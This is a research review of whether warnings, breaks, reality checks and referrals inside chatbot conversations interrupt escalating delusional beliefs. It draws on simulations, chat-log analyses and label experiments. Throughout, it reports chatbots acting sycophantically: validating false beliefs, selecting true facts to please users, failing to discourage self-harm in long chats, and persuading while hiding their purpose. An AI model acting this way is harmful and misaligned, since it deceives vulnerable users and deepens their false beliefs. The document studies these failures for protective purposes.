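# Do warnings, breaks and referrals inside chatbot conversations interrupt escalating harmful beliefs?

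## What the interventions are and what it would mean for one to work

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can keep a conversation going for hours or resume it over weeks. Some people have come out of such conversations falsely convinced that they have made a great discovery, that the chatbot is conscious, or that someone is watching them. The press often calls this "AI psychosis". When the American Psychological Association (APA) surveyed psychologists about patients who use chatbots, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions.

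Companies and legislators have responded partly with messages to the user: a notice that the chatbot is a machine, a statement that the belief is mistaken, a suggestion to pause, or the number of a crisis line. These messages are easy to add, but whether they help someone whose belief is already escalating depends on what each message is meant to change and what counts as help.

### Which beliefs are at issue

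A belief is escalating and harmful if the person becomes more certain of it during the conversation and explains away evidence against it, and if it harms someone, for example by causing them to lose sleep, savings or a marriage, or by putting them in physical danger. Rising certainty alone would also describe a student learning algebra, and many people hold odd beliefs that harm no one.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically defines a delusional spiral as a run of conversation in which the probability a user gives to a false claim keeps increasing from round to round. It calls the spiral catastrophic once that probability reaches a threshold, 99% in the simulations. The threshold represents the point where someone might act dangerously on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination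 appointment.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They add that delusions vary widely in how certain the patient is (clinicians call this conviction), how far the belief shapes behaviour and how much distress it causes. A spiral may end in a belief that fits the DSM definition, but earlier on the belief is not yet fixed, and a message is presumably more likely to work.

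"Delusional spiral" implies no diagnosis. Psychosis usually means delusions together with other symptoms, such as hallucinations and disorganised thought, so Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions". The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, interviewed in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, made a similar distinction. He and his colleagues examined 17 reported cases and found clear signs of delusional belief but no hallucinations or disordered thought.

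### How a conversation can feed a belief

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), written by psychiatrists and AI researchers, gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper argues that neither the chatbot's flaws nor the user's would produce the effect alone.

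The main tendency on the chatbot's side is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and validating them whether or not they are right. It comes largely from training. Developers ask people to score sample replies and then adjust the model towards replies that score well, and people tend to like being agreed with. The chatbot also receives the conversation so far as input at every turn, so a user's earlier messages shape the tone and content of the next reply. Users have their own tendencies, including confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting evidence as support for what they already believe, and motivated reasoning, which leads them towards comfortable conclusions. People also attribute feelings and intentions to things that talk.

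Suppose a user mentions a half-formed suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as plausible and elaborates on it confidently. To the user, this reads like a second opinion from a knowledgeable outsider, although most of it is the user's own idea reworded. The user writes back with less doubt. That message becomes part of the input for the next reply, which goes a little further. A friend might have objected by now, but the user is talking to the chatbot instead. Dohnány and colleagues called the result an "echo chamber of one".

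In the version that *Nature Mental Health* published in 2026, Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user and the chatbot for ten turns. The simulated user began as an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch. The researchers varied the user's degree of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six manners, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Another copy of the model scored each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid next message from the user (regression coefficient 0.374), and a more paranoid message from the user predicted the same from the chatbot (0.450). No human took part, so this is evidence about how readily a chatbot adapts to a suspicious user, but hardly any about how a person's conviction changes. Dohnány and colleagues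 call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common such loops are.

If the account is roughly right, an intervention could break the loop by lowering the user's trust in the replies, adding contrary evidence to the conversation, pausing the exchange, or bringing in another person.

### Four families of message

Disclaimers give the user information about the chatbot. The simplest kind is an identity disclosure, which states only that the user is talking to AI. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to display a notice that "the user is not communicating with a human", at the start and at least every three hours. A New York State bill had a longer wording, which described the companion as "a computer program and not a human being", unable to feel human emotion. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes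 of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the state legislator Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process" of growing attachment.

That theory assumes that attachment is what makes people believe the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues found little direct evidence for this. In one study they cite, which used a general-knowledge task, seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious did. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a brilliant machine learns nothing from a notice that it is a machine. Two other kinds of disclaimer give more information. A behaviour warning describes how the chatbot may mislead, for example by agreeing when the user is wrong. An intent disclosure states what the chatbot has been instructed to achieve, such as persuading people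 of a particular view. Disclaimers typically appear before any escalation has begun, or on a timer regardless of what the user is writing.

Reality-check prompts address the belief itself, either by asking the user to test it or by stating evidence against it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains a sample reply to a frightened user who thinks aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The reply's central line is "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." A prompt like this can only come after the user has stated the belief, which may be well established by then.

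Session breaks are suggested or enforced pauses in a conversation. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping. OpenAI shows the reminder during long sessions, so it can reach users whose harmful beliefs are escalating as well as those doing something unrelated, such as a tax return. Other designs trigger the break based on what the user is saying.

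Referral nudges point the user to a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. They usually come last, once distress or danger is visible. OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft, for example, suggests a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, and adds "You can even text 988", the number of the American crisis line. A few lines later it continues with "Let's keep talking", so a single message can refer the user to other people and also invite them to continue with the chatbot.

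Any measure that responds to content depends on detection, so a just-in-time alert, a warning shown when a problem is detected, is only as timely as the detector. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT may correctly offer a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, then fail to respond safely many messages later. OpenAI has also said that some risks show only when many turns, or several separate conversations, are read together. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry earlier warning signs forward to later chats, but that work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not delusional beliefs.

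### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers studying product warnings faced the question of what counts as success decades ago. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning has to pass through attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it affects behaviour, so a warning can be noticed and still fail. The paper also recommends that a warning identify the hazard, explain the consequences and give instructions for avoiding them. An identity disclosure does none of these things, so by that standard it is barely a warning.

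For chatbots a similar ladder has five rungs:

1. The user notices the message, and can recall it afterwards.
2. The user thinks differently of the chatbot, for instance trusts it less.
3. The user holds the belief less strongly. Researchers usually ask for a rating from 0 to 100.
4. The user acts differently: logs off, goes to bed, leaves the savings alone, phones a sister.
5. The change is still there weeks later.

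In an invented case, Martin has spent two weeks telling a chatbot that his neighbours signal to each other about him with their porch lights, and he rates his certainty at 90 out of 100. He then sees a banner warning that the chatbot may agree with him even when he is wrong. He thinks this is a fair point, and his rating of the chatbot's trustworthiness drops from 8 to 5. But he reasons that he saw the lights himself, and his certainty stays at 90. A study that measured only trust would count the banner as a success even though his belief had not weakened.

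Something similar happened to Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose spirals became public. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic, as Chandra and colleagues point out, but kept spiralling.

Suppose instead that Martin sees a reality-check prompt and has to write down two other explanations for the lights. He thinks of timers and motion sensors, and his certainty falls to 70, but he still goes next door that night and shouts. Or suppose the chatbot closes for eight hours. Martin sleeps and shouts at no one, but in the morning he is as certain as before. The break works better for the neighbours than the prompt, at least for that night. It improves his behaviour without changing his belief, so people do not always reach the rungs in order.

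### Terms for reading the experiments

If people who take breaks are less deluded than people who do not, the breaks may have helped, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to take them. Random assignment removes this ambiguity because chance decides who sees the message, so the groups differ only by luck in everything else. The control group sees no message or a neutral one. Researchers need this group to tell how far conviction would have fallen by itself.

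Preregistration means researchers publish their hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data. This matters here because a team that measures all five outcomes on the ladder has five chances to find an effect and might report only the one that changed.

An effect size is a measure of how large a difference is. The common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the spread of individual scores. If people who saw a warning average 66 on conviction, the control group averages 70 and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4/20, or 0.2. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) follow the convention of calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

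A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. With about 85 people in each group, a measured d of 0.2 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, which is compatible with both no effect and a medium one. With 400 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.06 to 0.34.

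Effects also tend to shrink between what people think or intend and what they do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), covers 47 experiments that succeeded in changing what people intended to do. Intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. Conner and Norman's review also concludes that medium-sized changes in attitudes or intentions produce small changes in behaviour. Much of this research concerns matters such as exercise and diet, where people often want to change. Someone who believes their neighbours are conspiring has no such wish, so the drop in effect between belief and action could be quite different.

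### Why volunteers may not stand in for people in a spiral

Most experiments recruit ordinary adults online, and hardly any of them will be in the state the messages are meant for. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues cite would include about 490,000 such people, but a random sample of 1,000 users would contain fewer than one on average. Spirals without those signs may be more common, though nobody has a good count.

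How far a prompt moves even a perfectly rational person depends on how convinced they already are. If a piece of evidence is strong enough to halve the odds that a belief is true, someone who was 55% sure drops to 38%, while someone who was 99% sure drops to 98%. The same prompt would therefore lower belief by 17 points in a mildly persuaded volunteer and by one point in a person deep in a spiral, even if neither of them explained the evidence away. An interviewee in National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* describes psychosis in which delusions have reached 100% conviction as treatable in a number of cases but not reversible. However, that is a severe illness, which many people in a spiral may not have.

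Volunteers also differ in other ways from the people these interventions are meant to help. Dohnány and colleagues cite research showing that people with psychosis tend to form overconfident beliefs on little evidence, and that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which makes long conversations with a chatbot more likely. A volunteer who has talked to a chatbot for twenty minutes about an assigned topic has no relationship with it to protect and hasn't told anyone about a great discovery. Morrin advises families against directly challenging a relative's delusion because a challenge can cause defensiveness and distrust. A blunt reality-check prompt that lowers conviction in volunteers might therefore strengthen it in someone like Martin.

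Recruiting people with escalating harmful beliefs is slow. From September 2025 to January 2026, Moore and colleagues advertised for chat logs. They also received some through a support organisation, and ended with 19 usable participants. In each case, the user or a family member already considered the experience harmful, which someone in the middle of a spiral may not.

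## What formal models predict about warnings, factual chatbots and breaks

People whose harmful beliefs are escalating are hard to recruit for studies, so some researchers simulate them. They write a rule for how a user forms beliefs from a chatbot's replies, then run the conversation thousands of times, with and without a warning. The results apply to real people only as far as the rule describes them accurately. But a simulation can include a user who fully understands the warning and reasons without error. If that user's harmful beliefs still escalate, better wording alone is unlikely to protect real users.

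### How Chandra and colleagues simulate a spiral

The simulated user wants to know whether some claim is true, say that a vaccine is dangerous. The claim is false, but the user starts at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion for or against the claim.
2. The bot gathers some data. Each item supports the false claim with probability 2/5 and the truth with probability 3/5, so the evidence is noisy but leans the right way.
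3. The bot picks what to report. Some of the time it replies sycophantically, with whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it reports an item at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every rate. They counted the conversations in which belief in the false claim reached 99%.

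They then tested two remedies. One makes the bot factual, so that it can still choose replies to please the user but only from true items, rather like a chatbot that cites real sources. The other warns the user. An unwarned user assumes that every reply is an honest item picked at random. A warned user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, which is more than any behaviour warning on a real product conveys. The warned user still has to work out from the conversation how often the bot chooses replies that way.

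| | Bot may invent data | Bot reports only true data |
|---|---|---|
| **Unwarned user** | Catastrophic spirals become more common as sycophancy rises | Fewer than with inventions, but still rising, and clearly above the impartial bot's rate when only 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| **Warned user** | Far fewer at every rate; still above the impartial bot's level when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic, then declining from 60% | Fewer than for unwarned users, but above the impartial bot's level from 20% upwards, and more than with inventions |

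Both remedies help, but even together they leave some of the added risk in place.

### The same replies, with and without a warning

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and the 99% threshold corresponds to odds of 99. An unwarned user assumes that a confirming reply has probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each confirming reply therefore multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each disagreeing reply divides them by 1.5. Starting from 50%, the odds reach about 86 when confirmations outnumber disagreements by 11, and pass the threshold at about 130 when the difference is 12.

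An impartial bot seldom leads anyone that far, because its evidence tends to favour the truth. The chance that confirmations of the false claim ever outnumber disconfirmations by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Suppose a warned user knows that half the replies are sycophantic and keeps voicing the false view to a bot that can invent data. The sycophantic replies agree whether or not the claim is true. The probability of agreement is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is false. Each agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so it takes about 35 of them to push the user's confidence past 99%. A disagreement is still as strong evidence as it would be from a fully honest bot, because only honest replies can disagree, and it cancels about three agreements.

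Because the claim is false, ten typical replies would contain seven agreements and three disagreements. These replies raise the unwarned user's confidence in the claim from 50% to 84%, while the warned user ends at 43%.

In this example, the user knows the sycophancy rate. In the simulations, the user starts by treating every rate as equally likely and has to infer the true one, mainly from how closely the replies follow the user's stated opinions. If the user leans one way and then the other, and the bot endorses both, the sycophancy is obvious. When most replies are sycophantic, this becomes clear quickly, and the user discounts the bot and stays near 50%. When a fifth or a third are sycophantic, the user correctly concludes that the bot is often informative and gives weight to all its replies, including the sycophantic ones. The honest replies usually outweigh the sycophantic ones, but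 in an unlucky run they also point the wrong way, and the user spirals.

Someone who voices the same view in every message gets little of this evidence, because an honest bot would also agree if the view were right. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) suggest that users test the bot by opening several separate conversations from a neutral position, leaning slightly one way or the other, and seeing whether it supplies conflicting evidence. However, someone who is already certain has no reason to try this test.

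Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases in risk that remain for a warned user as small. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts at 50% and has a correct picture of the bot will reach 99% certainty of something false in at most about one conversation in 99. For the warned user, this limit holds on average across all sycophancy rates, so spirals could be more common at low rates and rarer at high ones. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a good reason not to rely on warnings alone, and also a reason to use them if real readers respond anything like the simulated one, which only experiments can show.

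### Why true facts can mislead

A bot that is not allowed to invent anything can still mislead if it has enough facts to choose from. Suppose it looks at five items in each round. Each has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The bot reports a supporting item and leaves out the rest.

Limiting a sycophantic bot to facts also makes its sycophancy harder to notice. A bot that invents facts can agree with whatever the user says, so its replies closely follow the user's opinions. A factual bot sometimes finds no fact that supports the user's opinion and has to disagree, which makes it look more independent than it is. Chandra and colleagues guess that this is why warned users did worse with the factual bot. Checking the bot's sources would not help, since every item it reports is true.

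In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar result with a different model and then test it on people. Their simulated user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies examples that would be likely if the hypothesis were correct. The user treats these examples as a fair sample of the world. Each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with, but beliefs averaged over many users get no closer to the truth.

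In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people can easily guess a narrower one, such as "increases by two". With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 over three rounds. When the chatbot instead showed random even-number sequences, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. So the way valid examples are selected can keep people confident in a wrong answer. But this was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and more people in the random-sequence group left without giving a final rating, which may have distorted the comparison of confidence.

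### What a pause does in these models

Chandra and colleagues did not simulate breaks, but their equations imply that a break alone would not change a user's belief, because belief changes only when a reply arrives. A user who stops after round 40 with a belief at 95% and comes back the next morning would start round 41 at 95%.

On this account, a break therefore helps only if the user encounters outside evidence during it, and it might help a lot if they spend it with a knowledgeable friend. An independent fact as strong as one of the bot's items cancels only one confirmation, so a user who has just passed 99% would need 12 such facts, or one piece of evidence as strong as all 12 together, to get back to 50%.

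Ghosh and colleagues assume instead that, without the chatbot, conviction drifts back to a personal resting level. That level is r₁/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ is the rate of pull towards the delusional view and r₂ the rate of pull towards the objective one. The chatbot adds a push of strength *a*, the product of how much it echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. If both pulls have the same strength *r*, the user's scepticism prevails as long as *a* is below 2*r*. Above that point, even a slight leaning grows into a lasting conviction.

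Breaks can work under these rules. With r₁ = 0.4, r₂ = 0.6 and *a* = 2, a user's belief can get stuck at about 84% while they talk to the chatbot. The tipping point is about 61%, and the resting level without the chatbot is 40%. If the user returns from a short break at 70%, the replies push belief back up to 84%. If the user returns from a longer break at 55%, the chatbot echoes the growing doubt and belief keeps falling. A reality-check prompt must also get the user past the tipping point, or its effect soon wears off. For a user whose two pulls are equal, the resting level is itself the tipping point, so a break only delays the rise in belief.

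Nobody has fitted these numbers to people, so a designer cannot use the model to work out whether "longer" means an hour or a month. The model also cannot show whether warnings work, because Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting the user's love of flattery close to zero, which assumes that this part of the loop is switched off. Even then, a bot that picks true evidence to suit the user brings the loop back, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

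Whether outside evidence reaches a user depends largely on other people, whom the earlier models leave out. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates a social network in which a chatbot and neighbours influence each user. Left to themselves, the users stay deluded. If a few well-connected members learn the truth and keep spreading it, the average belief eventually tips back towards the truth. The simulation does not include withdrawal from friends, which is often part of a real spiral.

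### The chatbot's influence on itself

In all these models, the bot responds to what the user currently believes. A real chatbot also receives its own earlier replies as input. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of these people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

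A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The labels are rough, since the majority of human raters agreed with only about two-thirds of the flags on users' messages. Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades turn by turn. The statistical model allows for four such effects, of the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on itself.

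| Path | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average effect on the odds that a message endorses a delusion | Messages with odds raised at least 7.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.5 | 0.8% |
| User to self | 2.40 | × 1.5 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to self | 2.52 | × 3.0 | 25.8% |

Removing the path from chatbot to user made the model fit the data much worse, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway. The strongest path ran from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, so once it had begun endorsing a delusion, it tended to continue. A delusional message from the user had a sharp effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded within a turn or two.

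This evidence is about prediction, and it is harder to establish causes. If a conversation stays on one delusional topic for an hour, the chatbot's earlier replies will predict its later ones even if the topic causes both. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could distort their results, and they think it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, which would involve inducing long delusional episodes. Their labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from how certain those people were.

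### A pause or a fresh chat

If the chatbot's earlier replies do sustain the delusion, a pause leaves the main problem in place. When the user returns to the same conversation eight hours later, the chatbot's next reply still draws on everything it said before. Starting a new conversation without the old messages would remove that influence, so it may matter more than the length of the pause. This is an inference from the findings, because Mehta and colleagues tested neither pauses nor new conversations. Their model measures time in turns rather than hours, and it assumes that all influence resets to zero at the start of each conversation.

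With their average estimates, the model predicts that after ten endorsing replies in a row, the chance that the next reply also endorses the delusion is about 77%, even if the user has written nothing delusional in the meantime. In a fresh chat, the chance is about 7%. But a fresh chat doesn't change the user's belief, and the chance rises to about 21% if the user opens by stating the delusion, as someone with a strong conviction well might.

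More direct evidence comes from replaying old conversations to newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had been through spirals and varied how much of the earlier conversation GPT-5.4 received. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how many of the chatbot's earlier replies had been delusional. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Starting a new conversation would presumably reverse some of this, but the replays had no live user reacting to the chatbot.

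A longer conversation history can also make a chatbot intervene more firmly. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots none, part or all of a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher had played a man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Human raters scored the next replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly as the history grew, and often used the established relationship to do so, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes. In a fresh chat, chatbots like these would lose the evidence that something is wrong. The study used a single role-played conversation and mostly one reply per prompt, so it cannot settle which chatbots would benefit from a reset, but it suggests that one rule for all chatbots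 would be unwise.

Memory features carry information from one conversation into the next, so a new chat is only partly fresh when memory is on. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of interactions from 38 people and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports that memory systems may increase sycophancy across sessions.

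### What the equations leave out

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model has no stake in the answer. A person who hopes to have made a great discovery may give every agreement full weight and explain the disagreements away. Such motivated belief would remove what protected the warned user in the worked example, where one disagreement outweighed three agreements. The user's love of flattery in Ghosh and colleagues' equations comes closest to such a motive, but it is a single number that never changes during the conversation.

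The models also leave out attachment. Someone who believes that a particular chat contains a conscious companion may refuse to start a new chat, or may go straight back to the old one. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that sycophancy and reinforced beliefs explain only part of what happens, because some people undergo a deeper change that it calls "existential drift". If so, the probability a user gives to a single claim captures only part of what has gone wrong.

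At least one omission could instead make the models too pessimistic about warnings. The simulated user has to continue for all 100 rounds, while a real user who took a warning seriously could close the app after ten.

The models also leave out physical factors such as sleep. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm from users and people close to them. Loss of sleep appeared in 15.7% and compulsive use in 13.0%. These are volunteered reports, so the true shares could be quite different. But if lack of sleep makes a belief harder to question, a break that lets someone sleep could weaken the belief without any new evidence, which Chandra and colleagues' equations do not allow.

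## Experiments on labels and disclosures

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the warned user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and reasoned about them without error. A real user sees a line or two of text and may not think about it again. In 2026, several teams tested such warnings in randomised experiments, and their results look contradictory. Warning users that a chatbot tends to agree with people had no detectable effect on how right the users felt, but warning them that it might be biased or trying to persuade them reduced its influence by a quarter to a half.

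### How a sycophantic chatbot changes people's view of a dispute

The experiment on sycophancy warnings reuses a design from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the original experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with the same title, the conflicts were ambiguous so that opinions could change, and fairly low-stakes to limit distress.

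Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their own behaviour 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, but they trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the effect sizes are about d = 0.6 for rightness and d = 0.26 for repair, a rough guide to how much harm a warning would have to undo.

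Everyone talked to one chatbot or the other, so part of the gap could come from the non-sycophantic chatbot moderating people's views. In an exploratory analysis, the preprint reports that this chatbot's replies mentioned the other person and their perspective more often. A label might lead someone to discount a chatbot's agreement, but it would not give them the other person's perspective.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the source of the advice matters. They asked 801 people to imagine being in a dispute and read a reply attributed to either a human or an AI. The attribution made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

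### Three banners above the same chatbot

For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the researchers recruited 2,800 people and analysed data from 2,610. Each had been in a dispute like one of four examples, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. All of them discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". A control group saw no banner. The other three groups saw one above the chat throughout:

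- The identity disclosure read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The behaviour warning began "This chatbot is AI" and went on "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- A longer behaviour warning added that research had found such agreement to be bad for people's relationships and well-being.

The identity disclosure had no detectable effect on any measure. Both behaviour warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity, fell by d = 0.18 with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Trust in the chatbot's performance and its perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either warning. People also rated themselves less likely to use it again, by 0.15 and 0.11 respectively. But they felt just as understood, validated and cared for as the control group.

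The effects on people's view of the dispute were smaller. The table gives each effect as d, with its 95% interval. A warning helps if it lowers rightness (how right people think they are) or raises willingness to repair.

| Banner | Self-perceived rightness | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Behaviour warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
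| Longer behaviour warning | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All six intervals include zero. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between perception and influence, and that warnings may give a false sense of protection. On the ladder of outcomes, the behaviour warnings had a detectable effect on the second rung (thinking differently of the chatbot) but not on the third (believing something less strongly). The repair questions measured agreement with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", so the study recorded what people felt they should do, not whether they did it.

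However, failing to detect a benefit does not show that there was none. Ibrahim and colleagues had set d = 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and planned to call a label ineffective only if the interval excluded a benefit that large. Two of the six results clearly pass this test, those for the effects of the identity disclosure and the longer warning on willingness to repair. The interval for the identity disclosure's effect on rightness ends right at the limit. The other three intervals, all for behaviour warnings, extend to benefits of 0.17 to 0.20.

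The gap is also less clear than it sounds, because the longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and self-perceived rightness by 0.09, which was not. If the whole loss of trust had carried over into people's judgement of themselves, the effect would have been only 0.11 to 0.18, around the smallest the experiment could reliably detect. Across the two groups that saw a behaviour warning, assuming equal group sizes, self-perceived rightness fell by about 0.085, with an interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01. For repair, the pooled estimate is close to zero and the interval ends at about 0.12.

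The warnings may have made people slightly less sure that they were right. The original effect of sycophancy was about d = 0.6, so a fall of 0.09 would undo about a seventh of the harm, and a fall of 0.20 about a third.

The lower intention to return could still matter, because someone who uses a sycophantic chatbot less is exposed to less sycophancy. But it was only a small change in a stated intention.

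The experiment is less informative about the American laws that require such notices on companion chatbots in order to interrupt attachment. The identity disclosure did not make people feel less cared for, but people form little attachment to an unfamiliar chatbot in eight turns.

### When the chatbot is trying to change people's minds

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an identity disclosure on a chatbot instructed to persuade. The experiment ran in the week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require that people know when they are talking to an AI. Each of 1,500 British adults rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with the chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, always argued for the policy. Its instructions were to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying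 to persuade.

One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner during it. A third group's card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and warned "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Their banner repeated the warning. Both groups that saw a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds.

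Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the identity disclosure and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. For the identity disclosure, the data rule out an effect of more than about two points in either direction, so this null result is much firmer than those for the behaviour warnings. The simple explanation is that 98–99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

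After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points (d = 0.25), and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. Only 79% of the group could recall the disclosure afterwards. Among people who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of about 8.6 points. They deliberately chose policies on which chatbots had proved persuasive. They cannot tell whether the reduction came from the card's stated aim, its description of the method or its statement that the chatbot would conceal its purpose.

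*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) suggests that a less detailed warning may be enough. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, some people read a short paragraph before the chat warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and "may present information in a biased or selective way". The chatbot then argued about housing policy in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other. Overall, warnings reduced the shift in people's attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

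The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was. The pooled reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, because these chatbots moved people less than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's did. The percentage is also uncertain because its baseline, the shift in the control group, may not have been entirely due to persuasion. The chatbot argued against whatever view people started with, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time. This drift doesn't affect the difference in points between the warned and unwarned groups, which was statistically significant.

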